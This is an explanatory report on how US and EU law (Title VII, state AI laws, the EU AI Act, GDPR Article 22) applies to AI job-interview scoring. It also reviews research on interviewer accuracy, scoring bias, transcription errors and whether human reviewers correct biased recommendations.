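In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It criticized Colorado's 2024 act by name, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the duties in New York, Illinois, California and Colorado continued.

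The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026, its first intervention in a case about a state AI law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. xAI argued that Colorado's act forced it to express the state's views through its software by requiring it to prevent "differential treatment or impact." The legislature replaced the act before any judge ruled on that argument. The new act's notice and explanation requirements give the federal government less to challenge, because a vendor can meet them without changing what its software produces.

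Only Congress could remove the state laws all at once. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The December order called for legislation to override conflicting state laws, and members of Congress have proposed bills, but none appears to have become law. The effect on applicants would depend heavily on a bill's wording. For example, a ban on state laws that single out AI could end the bias audits required in New York City and the explanations required in Colorado, but leave New Jersey's general discrimination law in place.

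### What a rejected applicant can still do

Private lawsuits don't depend on the government's priorities. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the June opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change to the statute. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) says applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

A woman whom the New York store rejected must first file a charge with the EEOC, normally within 300 days in a state that has its own discrimination agency. The EEOC can close the charge without investigating, but it then sends her a notice that gives her 90 days to sue. She would then have to sue before she could obtain the scores of all thousand applicants, which the EEOC could have demanded in an investigation.

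The small amount of money at stake is a bigger obstacle. In a disparate-impact case, Title VII allows back pay, a court order and lawyers' fees, but it allows damages for distress and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. The New York store hired 30 men and 20 women. With equal selection rates it would have hired 25 of each, so women lost five jobs. If a seasonal job pays $6,000, their combined back pay would be about $30,000, less whatever they earned elsewhere. Few lawyers would sue a national retailer and AWS for that, even with a chance of recovering their fees. A lawsuit covering hundreds of stores could be worth bringing, which is why Workday is trying hard to make its 15,000 opponents sue separately.

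## The EU AI Act: hiring interviews as high-risk systems

American courts usually test hiring software against discrimination law in lawsuits, after an employer has used it. The EU AI Act will require vendors to test and document such software before they sell it. The act treats AI for recruitment as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban, whether or not a person makes the final decision. But the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until then, a woman who applies to the retailer's Paris store has to rely on a few other parts of the act and on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, it does matter how much a person contributes to the decision.

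### How the act classifies an AI interviewer

Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The entry on recruitment covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Connect Talent falls under this entry because it evaluates candidates.

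Whether a hiring tool is high-risk depends on the vendor's intended purpose. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the vendor's sales materials and instructions both help determine that purpose. AWS advertises Connect Talent for hiring, so its contract clause against basing decisions solely on scores doesn't change the intended purpose.

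In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which include an example very close to Connect Talent. An AI system scores applicants' written or spoken answers in an online assessment and ranks the applicants to determine who gets an interview. The Commission considers this system high-risk. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final guidelines were due by the end of the year, and they don't appear to have come out yet. Even the final version won't bind the courts.

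Article 6(3) lets a vendor exempt a system on the list if it only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files

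The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. In its draft, software that shows an official the relevant legal provisions does preparatory work, but software that recommends an outcome or evaluates the case does not. A score for problem-solving is an evaluation, so it counts against AWS's best available argument, that Connect Talent only prepares a brief for the recruiter.

AWS would also fail because a system that profiles people can't use any of the exceptions. The act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behavior. Scoring the Paris applicant's answers meets that definition. Removing her name during the scoring probably doesn't help, since the retailer has to connect the score to her to hire or reject her.

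The classification also extends to the rest of the product. The Commission would exempt a program that writes a job description from requirements a recruiter has already chosen, but not one that generates the requirements itself or also evaluates candidates against the description. Connect Talent proposes the competencies and then scores candidates on them. When several AI components work together to influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as a single system, so AWS couldn't avoid the classification by splitting the product into separate agents.

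### Why the recruiter's final decision doesn't matter here

In its draft, the European Commission reasons that human involvement has "no effect on the classification" of a system because it can't change the system's purpose. Human involvement may help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but a vendor can't obtain an exemption just by requiring a person to take part.

Two of the Commission's examples resemble the retailer's plan. In one, recruiters can override every ranking, but the system is high-risk because its scores are the main input to their decisions. In the other, software checks applicants' backgrounds, and the employer puts flagged applicants at the back of the line or excludes them before anybody reads their files. That process formally includes human review, but it comes too late for applicants already excluded.

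The retailer can avoid New York City's bias audit by giving the interview a third of the weight. In Paris, the lower weight wouldn't stop Connect Talent from being high-risk, because the EU classifies the product rather than each employer's use of it. It would still be high-risk if the recruiter read all thousand transcripts.

AWS sells the same software to employers whose recruiters read everything and to employers whose recruiters read only a fifth. It could fairly argue that the first group creates less risk, but it can't know in advance how carefully each employer will review the scores. Most of its duties under the act concern design and testing, which it has to finish before the first interview.

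### When the act reaches software that runs in Virginia

Connect Talent runs only in American data centers, as far as AWS has announced, but the act can apply to it in two ways.

First, the act covers vendors that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. Supplying a system for use there in the course of business is enough, even if it is free, so letting a French company use the free preview could count. The preview's support for German and Italian suggests that AWS expected European customers. Its support for French, Spanish and Portuguese is weaker evidence, because those languages are also widely spoken in the Americas.

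Second, the act covers vendors and employers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. If its recruiter worked in Chicago, the retailer might argue that it used the scores in Illinois, but that argument looks weak because the scores determine who gets a job in Paris. The argument would fail if the retailer hired through a French subsidiary, because the act covers every employer established in the EU.

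A Parisian who applies to the retailer's New York store is less likely to benefit, since the retailer uses her score in New York.

### What AWS would have to do

From December 2027, AWS would have to run a risk management process for as long as it sells the interviewer. The process would have to cover risks from proper use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. A recruiter who rejects 800 people without reading their briefs breaks AWS's terms, but AWS can easily foresee it. A contractual ban alone wouldn't deal with that risk, so AWS might, for example, have the dashboard warn a recruiter who is about to reject somebody whose brief nobody has opened.

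AWS must train and test the system on data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it will score, taking into account where they live. Testing the system on American English speakers would give little evidence of how well it scores an applicant in Paris who grew up speaking French in Dakar. AWS would also have to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent them.

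AWS must document all this before it puts the system on the market, and the system must automatically log its operation. The instructions for employers must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", how it performs for specific groups. The instructions could therefore give the retailer some of the test results that AWS's contract doesn't promise, although AWS could argue about what is appropriate.

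The software must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but it is unclear what accuracy means for an interview score. AWS could compare the scores with those of experienced interviewers, or with how well the people hired later did their jobs. A system could do well on the first comparison by copying the interviewers' prejudices. The second takes months and omits everyone the employer rejected.

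AWS must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret and overrule its scores, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Connect Talent's dashboard does some of this by showing evidence beside each score. But sorting by score weakens oversight if the recruiter never looks past the first 200 names.

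Before selling the system, AWS must check it against all these requirements in a conformity assessment. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists the next steps: a signed declaration of conformity, the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods, and registration. The register for hiring systems is public. A vendor outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

AWS would carry out this assessment itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that outside assessors currently have a role for only one kind of Annex III system, biometrics. The EU's assessment covers much more than New York's audit, which is limited to impact ratios, but New York requires an independent auditor. An applicant in the EU would have to trust AWS's judgment unless a regulator examined the documents.

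AWS must also monitor the system after selling it and report serious incidents. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by the interviewer could count as one. A vendor that breaks its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If Connect Talent runs on a general-purpose model made by another part of Amazon, only the Commission's AI Office would supervise AWS. French authorities would still supervise the retailer, so an investigation into one interview could involve both regulators.

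### What the retailer would have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the main rules for employers. An employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need. For example, a recruiter who may overrule scores lacks that support if they have no time to read transcripts.

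The act doesn't explicitly require a person to review every score, so how much review the Paris applicant gets depends partly on AWS's instructions. If AWS repeated its contract's requirement to review all output in those instructions, ignoring the 800 transcripts would break EU law as well as the contract, and the retailer could be fined as much as AWS could. If the instructions required only regular spot checks, the retailer might comply by having the recruiter read 50 of them and investigate anything odd.

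The retailer must monitor how the system works and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the retailer has reason to believe the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell AWS and the authorities and stop using the system. An impact ratio of 0.67 might be such a reason, because EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, but the article doesn't require the retailer to calculate the ratio.

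The retailer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Before it uses such a system at the workplace, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It is debatable whether this second duty applies to software used only on outside applicants. French labor law already requires employers to tell both the works council and candidates about recruitment methods before using them.

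Under Article 86, a rejected applicant has a right to an explanation if she believes that a significant decision based on a high-risk system harmed her fundamental rights. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU didn't postpone this article, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an applicant rejected this winter probably can't use it.

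The retailer doesn't have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires one from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private company that runs hospitals as a public service could therefore have to do one for the same interview. The retailer does need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, because it systematically evaluates people with software and bases important decisions on the results. The act requires employers to use the vendor's instructions when they write the data protection assessment.

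The retailer's branding on the interview page creates another risk. Under Article 25, a company that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market legally becomes its vendor, though a contract may allocate the duties differently. The rule seems aimed at companies that resell software as their own, and a logo on a web page may not be enough to trigger it. Still, AWS's contract makes the retailer responsible for nearly all compliance, so the retailer should get a written statement that AWS remains responsible for the vendor's duties.

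### The case for the delay and the objections

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU delayed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act that took effect on July 27. The European Parliament and Council said in the law that they did so mainly because the technical standards explaining how vendors can comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. In their view, starting on time would have raised costs without good reason.

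The standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. A vendor that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, AWS would have to decide for itself how representative its data should be, and a regulator might disagree after AWS had built the product.

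The Commission wanted the duties to start only after it had confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, chose fixed dates instead (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Companies therefore know when the duties start, but the standards could be late again.

Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the omnibus as a rollback of digital rights, and the EU's data protection authorities also raised concerns about the delay. Applicants will go without the protections for another 16 months because other people missed deadlines. The new date falls after most Christmas hiring in 2027, so the Paris store can recruit for two more Christmas seasons before the duties begin. Vendors could have done much of the work, such as comparing scores by sex or writing better instructions,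 without final standards.

| Date | What begins | Effect on the Paris interview |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work | The software may not score the applicant's mood from her voice |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to disclose AI | She must know that she is talking to software |
| December 2, 2026 | End of the extra time for marking AI-generated content on systems already sold | The interviewer's synthetic voice probably needs a machine-readable mark |
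| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring | AWS must have assessed the system, and the retailer must oversee it |

Even the last date may not apply to Connect Talent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems placed on the EU market before December 2, 2027 have to meet the high-risk requirements only if they are substantially modified afterward. One lawful sale covers later sales of the same model if its design stays the same. If AWS sold the interviewer to a French employer next spring and left the design unchanged, it could keep selling it without a conformity assessment. This exemption has no end date for private employers, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

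AWS will probably want to change the product at some point, but it is less clear which changes would end the exemption. The omnibus refers to a significant change in the design. Replacing the scoring model would probably count, while a small adjustment to the rubric might not. The act defines a "substantial modification" by comparison with what the vendor planned in its original conformity assessment, but an exempt system never had one. The rule also gives AWS a reason to postpone improvements, including ones that would make the scores fairer.

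### What the act already requires

The duty to disclose AI has applied since August 2 (Lewis Silkin, 2026; COBALT, 2026). Under Article 50, AWS must design the interviewer so that people learn by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person, but AWS shouldn't rely on that exception, because it has been working to make the voice sound human. Article 50 doesn't give applicants a right to learn how the software will score them or to speak to a person instead.

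Employers must also take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use these systems. The omnibus weakened this duty, so the retailer no longer has to ensure that its recruiter reaches a sufficient level of understanding.

The ban on inferring emotions is much stricter. It prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. It took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Neither consent nor human review makes a banned system legal. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

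The article mentions the workplace but not job applicants, and an applicant answering questions at home isn't at work in the ordinary sense. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices extend the ban to candidates during selection and hiring. That reading makes sense because an applicant has even less power to refuse than an employee. The guidelines aren't binding, but a vendor would take a large risk by ignoring them.

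Whether the ban affects Connect Talent depends on whether the software analyzes the sound of the applicant's voice. The Commission reads the ban together with the act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which includes only systems that use biometric data. On that reading, the ban covers software that infers nervousness from an applicant's tone of voice, but not from a transcript. The text of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could read it more broadly. The act's definition of biometric data also doesn't require that the data can identify anyone, so a measurement of tone too crude to count as a voiceprint in Illinois could still fall under the EU's ban.

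An employer could break the rule by accident if its recruiter added "enthusiasm" to the competencies for the Paris store. The software would be scoring what the applicant said if it looked for an example of something she chose to do without being asked, but it would be inferring an emotion if it gave more points for a lively voice. Before adding such a competency, the retailer should ask AWS which kind of evidence the software uses.

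### Testing for bias with sensitive data

A bias test requires data on each group, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing data on race, health, religion or sexual orientation. Sex isn't on that list, so the retailer could compare men's and women's scores under the ordinary privacy rules. It would need an exception to do the same for race or disability.

The original AI Act allowed vendors of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extended this permission to employers and to other AI systems through a new Article 4a, which applies before the high-risk duties so that companies can prepare. The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary for that purpose. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed the weaker standard of necessity, but Parliament and the Council both rejected it.

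An employer has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. It must restrict access to the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, and delete it when the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The employer also must not share the data with other parties. This ban could make it hard to copy New York's outside audits, and the retailer might be unable to send AWS the data needed to find the cause of a gap.

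These limits protect applicants, since a file listing their race and disabilities could be misused for the discrimination it was meant to reveal. But the act doesn't require employers to use the permission in Article 4a, and many may decide that the test isn't worth the work of meeting the safeguards.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

For an applicant rejected this month, the GDPR matters more than most of the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble cites online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The retailer rejects 800 of its 1,000 Paris applicants on their scores alone, so each of those rejections appears to be such a decision.

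Article 22 makes exceptions when national or EU law authorizes the decision, when the person gives explicit consent, or when the decision is necessary for entering into a contract. The retailer would find it hard to rely on consent because it must be freely given, and an applicant who needs a job may feel unable to refuse.

The retailer's better argument is that automated rejection is necessary. European data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one position may need software to make a shortlist. But the Paris store has a thousand applicants, and a recruiter could read the remaining 800 briefs in about 67 hours. That is expensive, but probably not impractical enough to make automated rejection necessary. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a separate bill that would allow employers to use the necessity exception even when a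 person could have made the decision.

If the retailer relied on consent or necessity, it would still have to let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

The retailer might respond by having a recruiter approve all the rejections. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

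The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the agency could say that it hadn't made the decision and the bank wouldn't know enough about the score to explain it. According to the German court, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

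In Paris, every candidate who scores below the cut-off is rejected, so Article 22 would still apply to those rejections if a recruiter approved the list without reading the interviews. It is harder to say whether it applies to decisions about the 200 people on the shortlist. The recruiter would clearly be drawing strongly on the software if she hired the 50 with the highest scores, but probably not if she read the transcripts and often preferred someone with a lower score. The court didn't say where the line is between the two.

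The ruling could also affect AWS, which says, much as SCHUFA did, that it supplies scores and its customers decide. But SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business from data it had collected itself. AWS scores interviews on behalf of the retailer, so a claim about the decision is more likely to be brought against the retailer. AWS would have more responsibility if it used the recordings to improve its products.

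If Article 22 applies, the applicant can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In February 2025, the court explained what this means in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract. The company has to explain, in a way the person can understand, which of their data it used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court weighs that claim against the person's rights.

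The Paris applicant can also complain to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, without paying for a lawyer, or she can sue for compensation. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, so the retailer has a reason to answer her. It normally has one month to answer, so if she asks today, the answer is due in early January, after the Christmas job would have ended.

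## What experiments show about AI interviews and human review

Several of these laws place fewer requirements on an employer if a person reviews the software's output. That makes sense only if reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested AI interviewers, AI scoring and human reviewers, mostly in separate studies. None of the studies described here used Connect Talent.

### An experiment with 67,000 applications

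The largest experiment tested AI interviewing but not AI scoring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose between the two.

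Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. Applicants interviewed by AI were told at the start of the call that they were talking to AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a standardized test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, rated the interview on a three-point scale without any score from the AI, and decided whether to offer a job.

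| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

The AI interviewer led to about one more offer per hundred applicants. Only 15 percent of PSG's recruiters had predicted more offers after AI interviews, and 48 percent had predicted worse retention.

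The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so they may have been more lenient toward people they had not interviewed themselves. But lenient hiring should produce employees who leave sooner, and among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1 percent of those the AI had interviewed were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5 percent of the others. Jabarian and Henkel's revised *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired, although *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes that result as narrower than the other findings.

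A possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human recruiters more often ended a call early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, which saves time but leaves less information for judging the applicant.

PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Google Cloud helped fund the study, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at PSG after it ended.

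Because the experiment assigned interviewers at random, it is good evidence that an AI can conduct a useful interview for this kind of job. It provides no evidence on whether an AI can score one, because a recruiter judged everyone who completed the interview and the test. The retailer's recruiter, by contrast, never looks at 800 of her thousand applicants. The results therefore support using software to ask the questions and people to assess the answers.

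Hiring took longer under that arrangement. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, probably because the recruiter had to review an interview she hadn't conducted. The AI reached applicants a few hours sooner, but the whole process took a median of 22 days, compared with 19 for human interviews. AWS's promise of hiring within a day seems hard to reconcile with its requirement that employers review all the output.

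### Language models as scorers

The evidence on scoring comes from smaller studies, in which researchers gave interview answers to general-purpose language models. For *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues recorded practice interviews with 100 Indian students and 100 native English speakers in the UK and Ireland. They transcribed the answers, replaced names and places with placeholders, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate each transcript from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including hireability and storytelling.

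Both models scored the Indian transcripts lower than the UK ones for hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Only GPT-4o showed a significant gap on the fourth quality, self-promotion. The study's test statistics imply that, given one random transcript from each group, GPT-4o would score the UK one higher for hireability about 76 percent of the time and Gemini about 80 percent, counting ties as half.

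A gap of that size would drastically affect a shortlist. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants had average scores as far apart as GPT-4o's hireability scores were, and each group's scores followed a bell curve of the same width. An employer that advanced the top fifth of all applicants would take about 32.5 percent of one group and 7.5 percent of the other, for an impact ratio of 0.23.

Bias may not explain the gap. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had better stories to tell about work. Rao and colleagues adjusted for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and how confidently people spoke, and the UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling. But they didn't adjust for work experience, and practice interviews can't be used to determine who would have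 done the job better. Both models are now old, so the gap may be a different size in newer ones.

A second test in the same study is relevant to AWS's anonymization. The researchers inserted names that signaled different combinations of gender, region and caste into 50 of the Indian transcripts. GPT-4o's scores barely changed, and no difference held up in the follow-up tests. But the gap between the Indian and UK groups had appeared in transcripts without names. Hiding names may therefore do little to reduce score differences that come from how people talk or what they talk about.

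*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) isolated one such difference. For each of ten interview questions, the researchers wrote a confident answer and a hedged one with equivalent content, then had several models score both versions 20 times. The models consistently scored the confident version higher. If one group of applicants says "I think" more often than another, this bias could lower its scores without making the scores better at predicting who can do the job.

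Rao and colleagues, however, found no significant link between hedging and scores in their transcripts. This is compatible with the results from the paired answers, because real speakers who hedge more also differ in many other ways, which can hide the effect of hedging itself. The paired answers are therefore a better test of whether a model gives hedged answers lower scores, though the real transcripts better show how much hedging matters in practice.

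The scoring method may also matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found, using tweets, that models show more bias against African American English when they compare two texts directly. Connect Talent scores each competency against a rubric, which should avoid that problem as long as the software doesn't also compare applicants with each other.

### From a misheard word to a lower score

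Before a language model can score an applicant's spoken answers, other software has to transcribe them, and that software is more accurate for some speakers than for others. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes an older study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found that systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft all made more errors with African American speakers than with white speakers. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, reports the same pattern across many studies.

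Speech recognition accuracy also varies by accent. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites research showing that OpenAI's Whisper, the system Rao and colleagues used, is more accurate for North American accents than for British and Australian ones. It also cites an audit of popular speech recognition services that linked their accuracy to the geopolitical standing of the speaker's country of birth, even after accounting for linguistic differences. A common explanation is that developers train these systems on too little speech from the groups that the systems transcribe poorly.

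Suppose an applicant in New York who grew up in Lagos says that she calmed an angry customer and "offered a refund", and the software transcribes this as "offered to refuse". The AI interviewer chooses its next question from the text, so it asks why she refused, and she spends part of a short interview clearing up the confusion. The scoring model then finds no evidence that she solved the customer's problem. If a recruiter opens her brief, the low mark looks justified because the text beside it contains the same error. Only the recording would reveal the mistake, and nobody at the retailer will play it if the lost points move her from 190th place to 210th.

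Many transcription errors have no such effect. A language model can often infer the intended word from context, and the interviewer in the Philippines relied on this to handle unclear speech. Rao and colleagues checked 30 percent of their transcripts and found that most errors were in names, which they had removed anyway. Counting misheard words is therefore not enough to show harm. A more useful test is to correct the transcript, score it again and see whether the result changes.

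Some newer models process speech directly and need no transcript, but they can react to the accent itself. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the replies that three such models gave to speakers with different accents. The replies to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6 percent of head-to-head comparisons and lost overall to the replies for every other accent, mainly because they were less helpful. A second method of ranking the replies found no significant differences. The study did not measure how the models scored people. However, an AI interviewer's follow-up questions are also replies, and a less helpful question gives the applicant less chance to do well.

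These studies concern accent and dialect, so they don't show how well the software understands people who stammer or whose speech is hard to make out. An AI interviewer that treats a pause as the end of an answer would also interrupt these applicants before they had finished. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) recommends that employers allow longer pauses and written answers. Both are sensible, and written answers also avoid transcription errors.

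### Whether reviewers correct the software

*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reports a 2025 University of Washington experiment on how people respond to biased recommendations. The researchers analyzed the choices of 528 online participants who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable and not supposed to be picked, so participants had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

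They first chose without recommendations, then with recommendations that the researchers designed to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on that of three real language models. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, were as follows.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations that favored white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
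|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favored white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favored the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Recommended only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. They also followed the software when choosing candidates for low-status jobs, including sales associate. In an exploratory analysis, previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

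The design probably exaggerates the effect. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the software, and nobody's job was at stake. A recruiter who sees an excellent answer with a poor score has a stronger reason to disagree with the software.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) offers some support for human review. On a measure of gender fairness where higher is better, an AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters reviewed them, the selections scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 that recruiters achieved by searching manually. Overreliance on AI isn't universal in other fields either. Jabarian and Henkel cite studies in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and judges often overrode an algorithm's advice.

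Wilson and colleagues' results show a weakness in laws that define review by the reviewer's powers. Their participants could read every résumé and reject any recommendation, but most of them still copied the bias in the recommendations. A recruiter in Los Angeles could likewise understand the scores, read the transcripts and have full authority to overrule the software, as California requires, and still produce nearly the same shortlist as the software would have alone. Colorado's rule against defaulting to the software's output addresses this problem more directly, but it is hard to enforce because it is rarely possible to tell from one decision why the reviewer agreed with the software.

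The study also matters for New York, where an employer can avoid the bias audit by giving the score no more weight than any other criterion. Wilson and colleagues asked participants how important the recommendations were to them. Among those who answered "not important", severe bias in line with racial stereotypes changed choices by an average of only 4 percentage points, but severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49. A recruiter's own account is therefore poor evidence of how much a score counted.

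An employer could instead estimate a score's weight from its hiring decisions. Jabarian and Henkel did this for the ratings that recruiters gave interviews. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, but only about 7 points after an AI interview. Recruiters trusted the interview less when they hadn't conducted it, and gave more weight to the English test. The same calculation on Connect Talent's scores would show whether a score with a nominal weight of one third counted for more than that in the employer's decisions.

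### Training, explanations and hidden scores

Wilson and colleagues also tested a form of bias training. Before screening résumés, half of the participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links a racial group with an idea such as high status. The others took it afterward. Those who took it first chose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13 percent more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't count on this five-minute test to fix its reviews.

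The US National Institute of Standards and Technology funded the research, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). In the same article, Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said she did not want to place all the responsibility on the people who use AI, because its developers know the risks and need to reduce bias in their systems.

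Explanations are another possible remedy, and AWS already attaches reasons to its scores. Wilson and colleagues review earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes reduced overreliance, depending on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. But an explanation of an interview score doesn't help if it cites words that the software transcribed incorrectly.

Hiding the score until the recruiter has formed her own opinion seems more promising. Participants in the Washington experiment favored neither group when they saw no recommendations. But that round always came first, so it wasn't a clean test of hiding them. Jabarian and Henkel also cite a field experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci in which seeing AI scores changed recruiters' assessments. The hiring in the Philippines shows that recruiters can assess large numbers of AI interviews without an AI score.

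Hiding scores on the dashboard would not help the retailer's 800 other applicants, because the software has already used their scores to decide whom the recruiter sees. To protect them, the retailer would need the recruiter to read all 1,000 interviews in random order.

Applicants can also value human review for reasons other than its accuracy. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants thought better of an employer that had a manager review an AI's rejection. This gives employers a reason to offer review, but they could also benefit from advertising reviews that rarely change a decision.

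### What applicants gain and lose

Of the applicants in the Philippines who were offered a choice between interviewers and chose, 78 percent picked the AI. This may reflect convenience more than trust, because the AI could call at any hour, including right after the invitation. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says the AI's attraction "is that it's always available".

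In PSG's own survey of applicants, those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural than those interviewed by a person, but they rated its fairness about the same and would recommend the company as readily. The share who felt that the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender was 3.3 percent after AI interviews and 6.0 percent after human ones. Only 14 percent of the people PSG invited completed the survey. Applicants also can't usually tell how their results compare with other people's, so they may not notice a biased score after a polite interview.

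In 5 percent of the AI interviews with transcripts, the applicant ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and in another 7 percent the system failed. At those rates, the retailer would lose 50 of its thousand New York applicants to refusals and would have to call back 70 more because of system failures. If older or disabled applicants hang up more often, the interview puts them at a disadvantage that won't show up in a comparison of scores, because applicants who hang up never receive one.

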